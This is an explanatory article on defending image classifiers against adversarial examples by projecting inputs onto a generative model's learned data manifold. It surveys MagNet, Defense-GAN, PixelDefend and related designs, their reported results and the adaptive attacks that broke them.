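# Projecting Inputs onto a Learned Data Manifold to Defend Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples

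## Adversarial examples, generative models and the data manifold

A projection defense protects an image classifier against inputs that someone has altered to fool it. It uses a generative model, which is a neural network that has learned to make new images like those in its training data. The defense looks for the image most similar to the input that this model can produce, and the classifier labels that substitute instead of the original. Researchers hope the substitute keeps what the picture shows but loses the alteration. They began proposing such defenses around 2017 and have disagreed about their worth since, drawing on work about attacking classifiers and work about generative models.

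### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. The usual small example is classifying the handwritten digits in MNIST. Each digit is a 28 × 28 grey-scale image, stored as 784 numbers between 0 and 1, and the classifier has to return a digit from 0 to 9. A neural network computes a score for each possible label and returns the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), which is large when the network gives a low score to the correct label y of an input x. Two other image sets will come up often. CIFAR-10 has small color photographs in ten classes, with 3,072 numbers per image, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

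Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that, for every network and image they tried, they could find a nearly identical image that the network misclassified. They named these images adversarial examples. Two of their MNIST networks made no errors on images with random noise of standard deviation 0.1 per pixel, but deliberate changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced their accuracy to zero.

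*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) defines an adversarial example using two classifiers, a machine and a human annotator. The machine's label changes between the original and the altered image, the human's label stays the same, and the two images remain close in the features that the human perceives. Nobody can compute distance in those features, so researchers use a norm, a simple measure of the size of a change, instead.

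The altered image is x + δ, where δ is the change. The ℓ2 norm of δ is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the 784 pixels. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that turning one pixel of a digit from black to white gives 1.0 under both norms. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ norm of only 0.1, but an ℓ2 norm of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. An ℓ∞ limit thus allows a faint change everywhere, while an ℓ2 limit also lets the attacker concentrate the whole change in a few pixels.

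That allowance is the perturbation budget, ε. With it, the attacker's problem for a given image is:

maximize L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Common ℓ∞ budgets are 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255, or about 0.03, on CIFAR-10. The budget must be small for the problem to make sense. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, note that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, which would fool a person too.

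### Three standard attacks

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then moves each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss: x + ε · sign(∇ₓL). With ε = 0.25, the attack made one of the paper's MNIST networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

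Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this crude step works because neural networks behave much like linear classifiers, in which many small pixel changes can add up to a large change in the output. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose all 784 weights have size 0.1 and the attacker shifts each pixel by 0.1 in the direction of its weight's sign. Every shift then increases the total, which rises by 0.1 × 0.1 × 784 = 7.84. Shifts of the same size in random directions mostly cancel, and typically move the total by about 0.28. The gap grows with the number of pixels.

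Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step with many small ones. It starts from a random point within the budget, then repeatedly takes a step that raises the loss and, if the result is outside the budget, moves it back to the nearest allowed point. This move back is the "projection" in the name, and it involves no generative model. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

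The Carlini-Wagner attack instead searches for the smallest change that succeeds. It minimizes the size of δ plus c · g(x + δ), where g is a penalty that stays positive until the attacker's chosen label has the highest score. The attack searches over the constant c to balance keeping the change small against making it succeed. Carlini and Wagner used attacks of this type against defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and succeeded on every image.

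### What the attacker knows

The failure of defensive distillation shows how much results in this field depend on the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask researchers to state a threat model for every defense, covering the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the classifier, the defense and all their parameters, while a black-box attacker lacks that knowledge and may only be able to submit images and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues take the white-box case as the default, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. They allow the defender a small secret if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input. They concede that norm budgets are a "highly limited" picture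 of real threats, but keep them because a classifier that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones.

Results usually include two figures. Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under the strongest attack tried, so it is only an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest possible attack. An attack may fail because no adversarial example exists within the budget, or because many exist but the defense has made the gradients useless for finding them. Testing with an attack that predates the defense does not reveal which is the case. Evaluators therefore insist on adaptive attacks, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as attacks constructed after the defense is fully specified, with full knowledge of it.

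Even a sincere adaptive evaluation can fall short. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defenses from leading conferences and circumvented all of them, though nearly all had come with an adaptive evaluation. Most added no robustness. The attacks used only known tools and careful tuning. These tools included BPDA and EOT, two ways of getting usable gradients out of a defense that blocks or randomizes them. A robust accuracy that only a defense's designers have measured therefore deserves much less weight than one that outsiders have tried to lower.

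### Adversarial training, the standard alternative

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods*, sort defenses into four families: training on adversarial examples, adding randomness, projecting the input, and detecting attacks instead of withstanding them. Adversarial training is the yardstick for the rest. In the version of Mądry and colleagues, the goal is to find parameters that minimize the worst-case loss:

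minimize over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Each round of training runs PGD against the current network, then updates the network on the altered images with their correct labels. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, the resulting network had 98.8% clean accuracy and 89.3% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%, while the same architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training.

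Adversarial training has improved since, but it still lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from the RobustBench public leaderboard with ordinary classifiers. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the 8/255 budget has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% clean accuracy. On average, the models under that budget have clean accuracy 7.6 points lower than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. Adversarial training also requires retraining the classifier, which takes several times the usual computation, and the designer must choose the budget beforehand. On MNIST, the robust accuracy of the network from Mądry and colleagues fell sharply once the attack slightly exceeded the budget used in training. If it worked, a filter placed in front of an existing classifier would avoid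 these problems.

### Autoencoders, VAEs and GANs

Such a filter needs a model of what ordinary inputs look like. The three classic choices differ in what they map to what.

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which maps an image to a latent code (a short list of numbers), and a decoder, which maps the code back to an image. The two are trained together to reproduce the original image. Because the code is much shorter than the image, it can hold only the information needed to rebuild typical training images.

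Kingma and Welling introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE) in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). A VAE maps an image to a probability distribution over codes, normally a Gaussian, instead of a single code. The tutorial *From the Expectation Maximisation Algorithm to Autoencoded Variational Bayes* (2020) explains that the training objective has a term for reconstruction error and a regularization term, the KL divergence. The KL term penalizes the encoder when its distributions stray from a fixed Gaussian, which makes it possible to draw a random code from that Gaussian and decode it into a plausible new image.

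In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator network G maps a random latent code z to an image G(z), and a discriminator network maps an image to the probability that it is real. The two are trained against each other until, ideally, the discriminator can no longer distinguish generated images from real ones. Ian Goodfellow and others proposed the design in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). The word "adversarial" refers to this competition, not to adversarial examples. A plain GAN has no encoder to map images back to latent codes, so Defense-GAN, the best-known projection defense, has to search for the code for a given image. Diffusion models, a newer family of generative models, produce images by removing noise step by step.

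### The manifold hypothesis

The manifold hypothesis gives a reason to expect that a short code can suffice for an image of 784 numbers, or of 150,000. It holds that data with D numbers per input lie on or near a smooth surface (a manifold) of d dimensions, with d far smaller than D. Roughly, d counts the ways in which one example can differ from another. For a digit, these would include slant, size and stroke thickness. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024) support the hypothesis with two observations in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*. Drawing every pixel at random would practically never produce a natural image, so natural images must occupy a vanishingly small part of the space. They are not isolated points either, because a natural image can be deformed slightly to give another natural image.

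In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated the dimension of several image data sets. Their estimator uses the distances from each image to its nearest neighbors, since the number of neighbors within a given radius grows faster with the radius when the data spread out in more dimensions. Depending on how many neighbors they counted, they estimated 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 pixel values each. As a check, they ran the estimator on GAN images generated by varying only ten entries of the latent code, and the estimate settled near ten. The same check is impossible on real photographs because their true dimension is unknown. The exact estimates are therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt that the dimensions are orders of magnitude below the pixel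 count.

A single smooth surface is probably too simple a model of image data. Brown (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, found that a collection of separate manifolds with different dimensions fits common image sets better than one manifold. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) notes that images of one class seem to group together, and different classes lie apart. A GAN with one continuous generator and a connected latent space produces a connected set of outputs, so some of them have to fall in the gaps between classes.

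A trained generative model's possible outputs form its learned manifold, which stands in for the real one. If the MNIST manifold has at most 13 dimensions, at least 771 of the 784 independent directions at any digit lead off it. An adversarial example that has moved in those directions is off-manifold, while one that is still on the manifold, a plausible digit that the classifier gets wrong, is on-manifold. Projection can undo changes that move an input off the manifold, but it has no obvious way to undo changes that move it along the manifold.

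### Two senses of overfitting

Advocates of projection often compare a classifier's weakness to overfitting, and the word has two established meanings here.

Ordinary overfitting, which involves no attacker, means that a model's error is low on its training data and clearly higher on new data. Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network, for example, has 98% accuracy on its training images and 80% on validation images. Large networks overfit less than classical statistics would predict, and their test error usually falls or stays level as training continues.

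Adversarial training is prone to robust overfitting, in which a network becomes less robust on test data as training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD and tracked its error under attack. The error on test images fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, although the loss on attacked training images kept falling. On ImageNet, the test error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. Stopping training early recovered about as much robustness as most of the more sophisticated training methods of the time had claimed to add. Robust overfitting may not be inevitable. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, proved that some networks can fit their adversarial training data almost perfectly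 and still resist attacks on new data if the classes are well separated and the perturbation budget is suitable, though the proof does not guarantee that training will find such a network.

The typical network that falls to an attack fits neither description well. Before adversarial training, the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues classified 99.2% of its test images correctly, so it had hardly overfitted in the ordinary sense. It could not have overfitted in the robust sense because it had seen no adversarial examples in training. Under FGSM its accuracy was 6.4%. If overfitting caused that drop, it must be overfitting in some other sense, perhaps one that concerns the network's behavior in directions where it had no data.

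Researchers have drawn three different conclusions about how to use generative models to defend classifiers. Some would project each input image onto the learned manifold to remove perturbations in the directions where the classifier is weak. Others advise against relying on this projection, because they have found adversarial examples on the learned manifold and have broken the main defenses with adaptive attacks. Still others use the generative model to produce training examples for the classifier, or as the classifier itself.

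## How projection defenses work and what their authors reported

The research groups that proposed projection defenses in 2017 and 2018 generally argued that an attacker's change moves an image off the data manifold, where the classifier can behave erratically because its training data came from the manifold. The generative model can be trained on ordinary images alone, and most designs leave the classifier unchanged. The groups reported high accuracy under attack, but attackers later broke the main defenses, starting with MagNet in Carlini and Wagner's *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017).

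The designs differ mainly in how they find the substitute image. An autoencoder computes it in a single pass, while a defense that uses a GAN has to search for it.

### Projection in a single pass: MagNet

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) gives two reasons why a classifier mislabels an adversarial example. The example may be far from the manifold, as when a digit classifier has to assign a digit to an image that contains none. Or it may be close to the manifold but in a region where the classifier generalizes poorly. MagNet handles the first case with a detector, which rejects images that seem far from the manifold. It handles the second with a reformer, which replaces each remaining image with a reconstruction that the classifier then labels.

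The reformer is an autoencoder trained on normal images. Its output ae(x) should be almost the same as the input x when x is a normal image, and similar to x but closer to the manifold when x is adversarial.

MagNet's autoencoders did not compress images much. Judging by the layer sizes, the MNIST reformer reduced 784 pixels to 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers, and the CIFAR-10 reformer did not shrink the image at all. Meng and Chen instead trained it to remove slight random noise from its inputs. These networks could therefore reproduce many images far from the data manifold, which has far fewer dimensions.

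The detector relies on reconstruction error, E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖, where ae(x) is the autoencoder's output. An autoencoder reproduces images like its training data well and other images badly, so a large error suggests that x is off the manifold. The detector rejects an image if its error exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches smaller perturbations but also rejects more normal images. Meng and Chen set the threshold using only normal images held back from training, and on MNIST they allowed each detector to reject at most 0.1% of them.

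A small perturbation may barely change the reconstruction error, so for CIFAR-10 MagNet also has another type of detector, which uses the classifier itself. It compares the label probabilities for an image x with those for its reconstruction ae(x), using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Reconstruction should hardly affect the label probabilities of a normal image, but it may greatly change those of an adversarial image, even when the image and its reconstruction look alike. The comparison loses sensitivity when the classifier gives one label a probability very close to 1, which happens often, so the detector first divides the classifier's scores by a constant to spread the probabilities out.

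Meng and Chen first tested MagNet against an attacker who knew the classifier but not the defense. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell from 99.4% to 99.1%. In nine of the ten combinations of attack and budget they tried, MagNet handled more than 99% of the adversarial examples correctly. The Carlini-Wagner attack with an ℓ2 norm reduced the unprotected classifier's accuracy to 0%, while MagNet scored 99.5%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 90.6% to 86.8%, and the scores under attack ranged from 76.3% to 100%.

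Meng and Chen scored MagNet generously, counting an adversarial example as a success if MagNet either labeled it correctly or rejected it. That is how MagNet could score 100% against some attacks on CIFAR-10 while labeling only 86.8% of clean images correctly. The FGSM attacks on MNIST were also very weak, with perturbation limits of 0.005 and 0.01, where 0.3 is usual. Even without MagNet, the classifier labeled 96.8% and 91.1% of the altered images correctly.

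The results show that the reformer and the detectors complement each other. Raising the confidence setting of the Carlini-Wagner attack produces larger changes that fool the classifier more decisively. On CIFAR-10, the reformer corrected fewer examples as this setting rose, but the detectors caught more of them. The combined score dipped in the middle of the range, where the reformer had begun to fail and the detectors were not yet reliable, but it stayed above 80%.

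The reformer failed against an attacker who also knew the autoencoder. When Meng and Chen ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on the reformer and classifier together, every example it generated succeeded. They concluded that defending against white-box attacks was infeasible and proposed the weaker goal of defending against a "graybox" attacker, who knows the defense's design, training data and training procedure but not its parameters.

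To counter this attacker, they trained eight autoencoders together, with a loss that rewarded each one for reconstructing images well and for differing from the average of the eight. For every test, MagNet picked one at random as the reformer. Accuracy on adversarial examples made against one autoencoder was almost 0% when MagNet used the same one and more than 90% when it used another. With a random choice, accuracy was about 81%.

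The last figure, 81%, is 7/8 of roughly 92.5%, because the attacker's and defender's autoencoders differ seven times out of eight. The experiment measured how well an attack on one autoencoder carries over to the others. It did not test an attack on all eight at once, which Meng and Chen assumed would become harder as the collection grew.

### Projection by gradient descent

An autoencoder is differentiable, so an attacker who knows its parameters can attach it to the classifier and compute gradients through both. Ilyas, Jalal and colleagues proposed Invert and Classify to avoid this in *The Robust Manifold Defense* (December 2017). Their method discards the encoder and searches for a latent code that generates an image close to the input. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa independently developed a very similar method in *Defense-GAN* (2018), which they presented at ICLR.

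Both methods start with a trained generator G, whose parameters stay fixed. Put together, they process an input x as follows:

1. Draw R random latent codes from the distribution used to train the generator.
2. From each code, take L steps of gradient descent on z to reduce ‖G(z) − x‖², the squared distance between the generated image and the input.
3. Of the R resulting codes, keep the one whose image is closest to x, and call it z*.
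4. If ‖G(z*) − x‖ is at least η, a threshold chosen in advance, reject the input as unnatural.
5. Otherwise, classify G(z*) and return its label.

Ilyas and colleagues' original version of Invert and Classify used a single random start and included the rejection step. Defense-GAN added the restarts and optionally used the distance to detect attacks.

The defense restarts the search because a single run may not find the closest image. The generator is a nonlinear network, so the squared distance has many local minima. If the input shows a 9, descent that starts from the code for a 7 may end at the 7 that best resembles the input. Descent from a different starting point may reach a 9.

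Ilyas and colleagues borrowed the search from compressed sensing, which recovers signals from incomplete or noisy measurements. They treated the input as a noisy measurement of a true image that the generator can produce. For MNIST, their generator was the decoder of a VAE with a latent code of 20 numbers. For CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs, they used a GAN that turned 128 numbers into a color image made up of 12,288 numbers. They expected these codes to be too short to represent most adversarial noise.

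Samangouei and colleagues argued theoretically that projection should return clean images almost unchanged. If the networks are large enough and training converges to the true data distribution, the average distance between a real image and the generator's closest output shrinks to zero. This argument covers only clean images. They hypothesized that projection also removes adversarial noise, and tested this by experiment.

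Ilyas and colleagues found that projection lowered clean accuracy from 97% to 84% on CelebA, where the task was to classify faces as male or female. Under FGSM with a budget of 0.05, on pixel values running from −1 to 1, accuracy fell to 1% without the defense but only to 82% with it. With a budget of 0.2, the figures were 0% and 73%. Three versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack left the protected classifier with between 65% and 77% accuracy. At the 0.05 budget, most of the protected classifier's lost accuracy came from the projection, since the attack lowered it by only two more points. All these attacks targeted the classifier without accounting for the projection.

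The same paper reported that the learned manifold contained pairs of similar faces that the classifier labeled differently. It also proposed a variant for ImageNet that used an untrained network as the generator.

### How long to search

The number of gradient steps, L, affects both what projection keeps and what it removes. The search starts from a random code, so G(z) is at first an unrelated digit. With too few steps, the result may have the wrong shape, and the classifier may mislabel it even without an attack. More steps bring G(z) closer to the input, but under attack the input is x + δ, and the search cannot separate the original image from the perturbation. Broad differences in shape account for most of the distance at the start, so descent tends to reduce those first. Once they are gone, the perturbation makes up more of the remaining distance, and further steps start to reproduce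 whatever part of the perturbation the generator can express.

Samangouei and colleagues measured this on MNIST with ten restarts. The attacker trained a substitute classifier, ran FGSM on it with a budget of 0.3, and passed the resulting images to the protected classifier.

| Gradient steps L | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| 50 | 95.7% | 85.2% |
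| 100 | 97.3% | 89.5% |
| 200 | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| 400 | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| 800 | 99.3% | 93.2% |
| 1,600 | 99.6% | 90.8% |

Clean accuracy kept rising with the number of steps, L, while accuracy under attack peaked at around 400 steps and then fell. The best L therefore depends on the attack, which the defender does not know in advance. Samangouei and colleagues acknowledged that this could make the defense hard to tune.

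Adding restarts improved accuracy more than adding steps. With 100 steps (L = 100), a single start gave 70.4% accuracy on clean images and 53.3% under attack, while twenty starts gave 99.7% and 94.6%. Unlike the steps, the restarts can run in parallel. Projecting one small image with 200 steps and 10 starts (L = 200, R = 10) took about 0.7 seconds on a graphics card of the time.

The distance left at the end of the search can also be used to detect attacks, much like MagNet's reconstruction error. Samangouei and colleagues flagged an input as an attack if ‖G(z*) − x‖² exceeded a threshold. This worked better with more steps and more restarts, because a poor search leaves a large distance for clean images too. Small perturbations were difficult to detect without also flagging many clean images, because they are harder to distinguish from ordinary reconstruction error. Changing all 784 pixels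 of a digit by 0.3 produces a perturbation with a squared length of 784 × 0.09 = 70.6, but with changes of 0.1 the squared length is only 7.8.

### Defense-GAN's reported results

Samangouei and colleagues ran their main experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothing in ten classes. The generator came from a Wasserstein GAN, a variant that is easier to train than the original GAN. They set L = 200 and R = 10 and tested four classifiers, A to D, which they had trained on reconstructed images. They described the attacks as white-box and even gave the attacker the random starting codes. The attacks were FGSM, Carlini-Wagner, and RAND+FGSM, which takes a small random step before the FGSM step.

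The table gives the results for classifier A. FGSM and RAND+FGSM had a budget of 0.3. The last column shows results for adversarial training with FGSM examples.

| Data and attack | No attack | No defense | Defense-GAN | MagNet | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 99.7% | 21.7% | 98.8% | 19.1% | 65.1% |
| MNIST, RAND+FGSM | 99.7% | 17.9% | 98.8% | 17.1% | 77.4% |
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 99.7% | 14.1% | 98.9% | 3.8% | 7.7% |
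| Fashion-MNIST, FGSM | 93.4% | 10.2% | 87.9% | 8.9% | 79.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, RAND+FGSM | 93.4% | 10.2% | 88.8% | 9.6% | 44.7% |

With one classifier on MNIST, Defense-GAN apparently lost less than one percentage point of accuracy under any of the attacks. Results for the other three classifiers were similar, and the lowest accuracy was 91.6%, for classifier B under the Carlini-Wagner attack. The defense did less well against that attack on CelebA faces, where classifier A's accuracy fell from 96.5% with no attack to 82.1%.

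Neither competing defense in the table was at its best. MagNet's designers never claimed it could withstand white-box attacks, and the FGSM budget here was thirty times the largest they had tried on MNIST. The other defense, FGSM training, is weaker than the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, whose MNIST network resisted attacks far better at the same budget.

The paper's own black-box tests cast doubt on the figures for Defense-GAN. The attacker in these tests had to train a substitute classifier and attack that, which should have made the attacks easier to defend against. Yet classifier A's accuracy on MNIST was 93.1% with one substitute and 91.4% with another, compared with 98.8% under the white-box attack. The gap was much larger on Fashion-MNIST, where accuracy was 58.6% and 47.9%, compared with 87.9%. Samangouei and colleagues attributed the low black-box figures on Fashion-MNIST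 to the large perturbation budget, at which even people struggle to recognize the clothes, but the white-box attack had the same budget.

An attacker with full knowledge can also train a substitute, so Samangouei and colleagues' own results imply that classifier A's robust accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was at most about 48%. Their white-box attacks evidently failed to exploit the extra knowledge, so the 87.9% accuracy under those attacks is little evidence of how the defense would perform against an attacker who did exploit it.

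### PixelDefend, Cowboy and AutoGAN

Other designs kept the aim of returning an image to the region of normal data but changed the model or the search. PixelDefend, which Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, introduced two months before Invert and Classify, has no latent code. It relies on PixelCNN, a generative model that assigns a probability to every possible image. PixelCNN reads an image row by row, predicts each pixel value from the ones before it, and multiplies the predictions together:

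p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Song and colleagues found that adversarial examples had much lower probabilities than normal images, often by several orders of magnitude. To detect attacks, they ranked a new image's probability among those of all the training images and treated a very low rank as a sign of a possible attack. A low probability didn't necessarily mean that the classifier would get the image wrong, since random noise also lowered the probability but did little harm to the classifier. With perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, random noise reduced a standard network's accuracy from 92% to 87%, while the stronger attacks reduced it to 0%.

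To purify an image, PixelDefend looks for the most probable image within a set distance of the input:

maximize p(x*) over all x* with ‖x* − x‖∞ ≤ ε_defend

The limit ε_defend must be large enough to undo the attacker's change and small enough to preserve what the picture shows. Song and colleagues set it to 16/255 on CIFAR-10. Finding the single most probable image within the limit is infeasible, and a standard gradient-based optimizer usually made the images less probable. PixelDefend instead goes through the pixels in order, replacing each value with the most probable one within the limit, given the pixels already replaced. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* compares the design to a version of MagNet that uses a single model in place of the detector and reformer.

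*PixelDefend* reports in its abstract that accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 32% to 70% under the strongest attack tried, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The 70% came from combining PixelDefend with adversarial training and a rule that leaves some images unchanged. Song and colleagues chose the rule's threshold using knowledge of the likely attacks. PixelDefend in front of an ordinary network achieved 46%, and clean accuracy fell from 92% to 85%. These attacks, too, targeted only the classifier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* later reported that an attack on the whole system reduced the 46% to 9%.

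Cowboy, from Santhanam and Grnarova (2018), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN*, makes use of the discriminator D, the part of the GAN that Defense-GAN discards. The authors found that it consistently gave adversarial examples lower scores than real images. They used the score to detect attacks and also added it to the search, which minimizes:

‖G(z) − x‖² / 2σ² − log D(G(z))

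The first term keeps the result close to the input, and the second penalizes images that the discriminator rates as fake. The constant σ sets the balance between them. On MNIST, Cowboy raised accuracy under PGD from 2% to 81%. Under the basic iterative method, which is similar to PGD but has no random start, it raised accuracy from 2% to only 15%.

Santhanam and Grnarova also ran Defense-GAN, which scored slightly lower than Cowboy in nearly every test. On MNIST it had 74% accuracy under PGD and 12% under the basic iterative method, far below what Samangouei and colleagues had reported under their own attacks. But Santhanam and Grnarova trained a simpler GAN without tuning it, and they ran the search for 5,000 steps, well past the point where Defense-GAN's accuracy under attack had started to fall in the earlier experiments. Even so, a sound projection should have withstood these attacks,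 which did not take the defense into account. The result suggests that Defense-GAN's performance depended heavily on the quality of the GAN and the settings of the search.

*AutoGAN* (Lindqvist, Sugrim and Izmailov, 2018) uses an autoencoder as the generator of a GAN and trains it together with a discriminator that also serves as the classifier. The paper tested it only on the digits 3 and 7, so the discriminator had four labels: real 3, generated 3, real 7 and generated 7. To classify an image, AutoGAN passes it through the autoencoder and then adds the probabilities of the two labels for each digit. Projection takes a single pass, as in MagNet, but the autoencoder learns to produce images that are easy to classify as well as realistic.

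AutoGAN, trained without adversarial examples, reached up to 89% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 1% for an ordinary classifier. When the authors replaced the discriminator with a classifier trained separately on the autoencoder's outputs, accuracy never exceeded 50%, the level expected from guessing between two digits. They took this as a sign that the two networks had to work together. They also argued that this dependence made AutoGAN safer, since an attacker could access only the discriminator, and they computed their attacks on the discriminator alone. A white-box attacker has access to both networks, so the 89% does not measure white-box robustness.

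### The claim that the search is hard to attack

Samangouei and colleagues argued that Defense-GAN is secure because its gradients are difficult to compute. The difficulty comes from the search from x to z*, since the generator and classifier together form one ordinary network through which gradients are easy to compute. They wrote that an attacker has to "un-roll" the descent loop, treating its L steps as one long computation, and propagate the gradient back through every step.

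With a single start and a step size α, each step of the search is:

z_{t+1} = z_t − α ∇_z ‖G(z_t) − x‖²

The input x affects the new code in two ways. It appears in the distance, and it also influenced z_t through all the previous steps. The chain rule therefore gives:

dz_{t+1}/dx = (I − αH_t) · dz_t/dx + 2αJ_tᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, J_t contains the derivatives of the generated pixels with respect to the latent code, and H_t contains the second derivatives of the squared distance. With L = 200, the attacker has to apply this formula 200 times for each start. The effect of the early steps passes through a product of up to 199 matrices, and that product can shrink toward zero or grow very large. Samangouei and colleagues wrote that the computation becomes "increasingly prohibitive for large L".

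As evidence that a longer loop is harder to attack, they reported that classifier A's accuracy on MNIST under FGSM fell from 98.8% with L = 200 steps to 94.7% with L = 25. A simpler explanation is that 25 steps often give a poor reconstruction. With no attack, going from 200 steps to 25 lowered another of their classifiers' accuracy from 98.6% to 92.7%. The drop for classifier A was smaller than that, so it may have nothing to do with the attacker's gradients.

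Ilyas and colleagues had also tried and failed to attack an unrolled version of their search, which usually took more than 2,000 steps. They then tried to get around the search in two ways. They trained a substitute network to imitate the whole protected system and attacked the substitute, and they trained an encoder to imitate only the search, which turned the defense into a differentiable autoencoder. They could easily fool this autoencoder, but the resulting examples seldom fooled the original system. Both approaches tested the defense more seriously than attacking the classifier alone, although each depended on how well the imitation matched the real defense.

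Song and colleagues also unrolled PixelDefend. Their attack took about ten hours to process 100 images and returned each one unchanged because the gradients had vanished. They considered this one of several reasons to believe that adversarial examples for the full system were hard to find, and invited others to try. But the attack did not search the surrounding images, so it provides no evidence about whether adversarial examples exist there.

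Making exact gradients hard to compute provides weak security, since approximate ones may be enough for an attacker. Meng and Chen had been more cautious about MagNet, pointing out that a filter and a classifier together form a new classifier. Unless this new classifier agrees with human judgment on almost every image off the manifold, it has adversarial examples of its own, and a white-box attacker can look for them with the same methods.

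## The overfitting argument for projecting onto fewer dimensions

The main argument for projection is that it should spare the classifier from having to learn high-dimensional noisy images. When they proposed Invert and Classify, Ilyas and colleagues pointed out that the classifier "has never been trained on objects far from natural images". They added that the noisy images within reach of even a small perturbation fill far more dimensions than natural images do and are much harder to learn.

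This rationale runs together three claims:

- The training data do not determine what the classifier does off the manifold, so its behavior there is arbitrary.
- Teaching the classifier to behave well in the space around the manifold would take far more examples than teaching it to classify images on the manifold.
- Projection leaves the attacker far fewer directions in which to move an image.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. Arbitrary behavior off the manifold would explain why classifiers are weak, and the number of examples needed would explain why more training is a poor remedy. Neither guarantees that projection works, because an attacker who knows about the projection can still perturb inputs along the directions it keeps.

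### A linear classifier with idle weights

The argument is strongest in a simple example. Suppose a linear classifier has 784 inputs, and all the training and test data lie on a flat 20-dimensional subspace. The classifier's score is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the sign of the score determines which of two labels it assigns. If we rotate the coordinates to line up with the subspace, 20 of the weights apply to directions within it and the other 764 apply to directions perpendicular to it.

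Gradient descent never changes those 764 weights. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is a weighted sum of the training inputs:

∇L = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

Every training input is zero in the 764 off-subspace coordinates, so the gradient is zero there too, and the idle weights keep their random initial values. If each has size 0.1, their norm is 0.1 × √764 = 2.76. If training gives the 20 useful weights a norm of 1, the full weight vector has a norm of √(1² + 2.76²) = 2.94.

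If an input has a score of 3, the smallest change that flips its label moves it directly against the weight vector. This lowers the score by 2.94 per unit of distance, so a change of norm 3 / 2.94 = 1.02 is enough. If a projection first returns the input to the subspace, the idle weights don't affect the score. The score then falls by at most 1 per unit of distance, and the attacker needs a change of norm 3.0.

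| | Without projection | With projection |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the clean input | 3 | 3 |
| Norm of the weights that matter | 2.94 | 1 |
| Smallest change that flips the label | 1.02 | 3.0 |
| Score after the attack that flips the unprotected label | 0 | 2.65 |

The projection nearly triples the change the attacker needs, and it alters no clean prediction, because clean inputs are already on the subspace.

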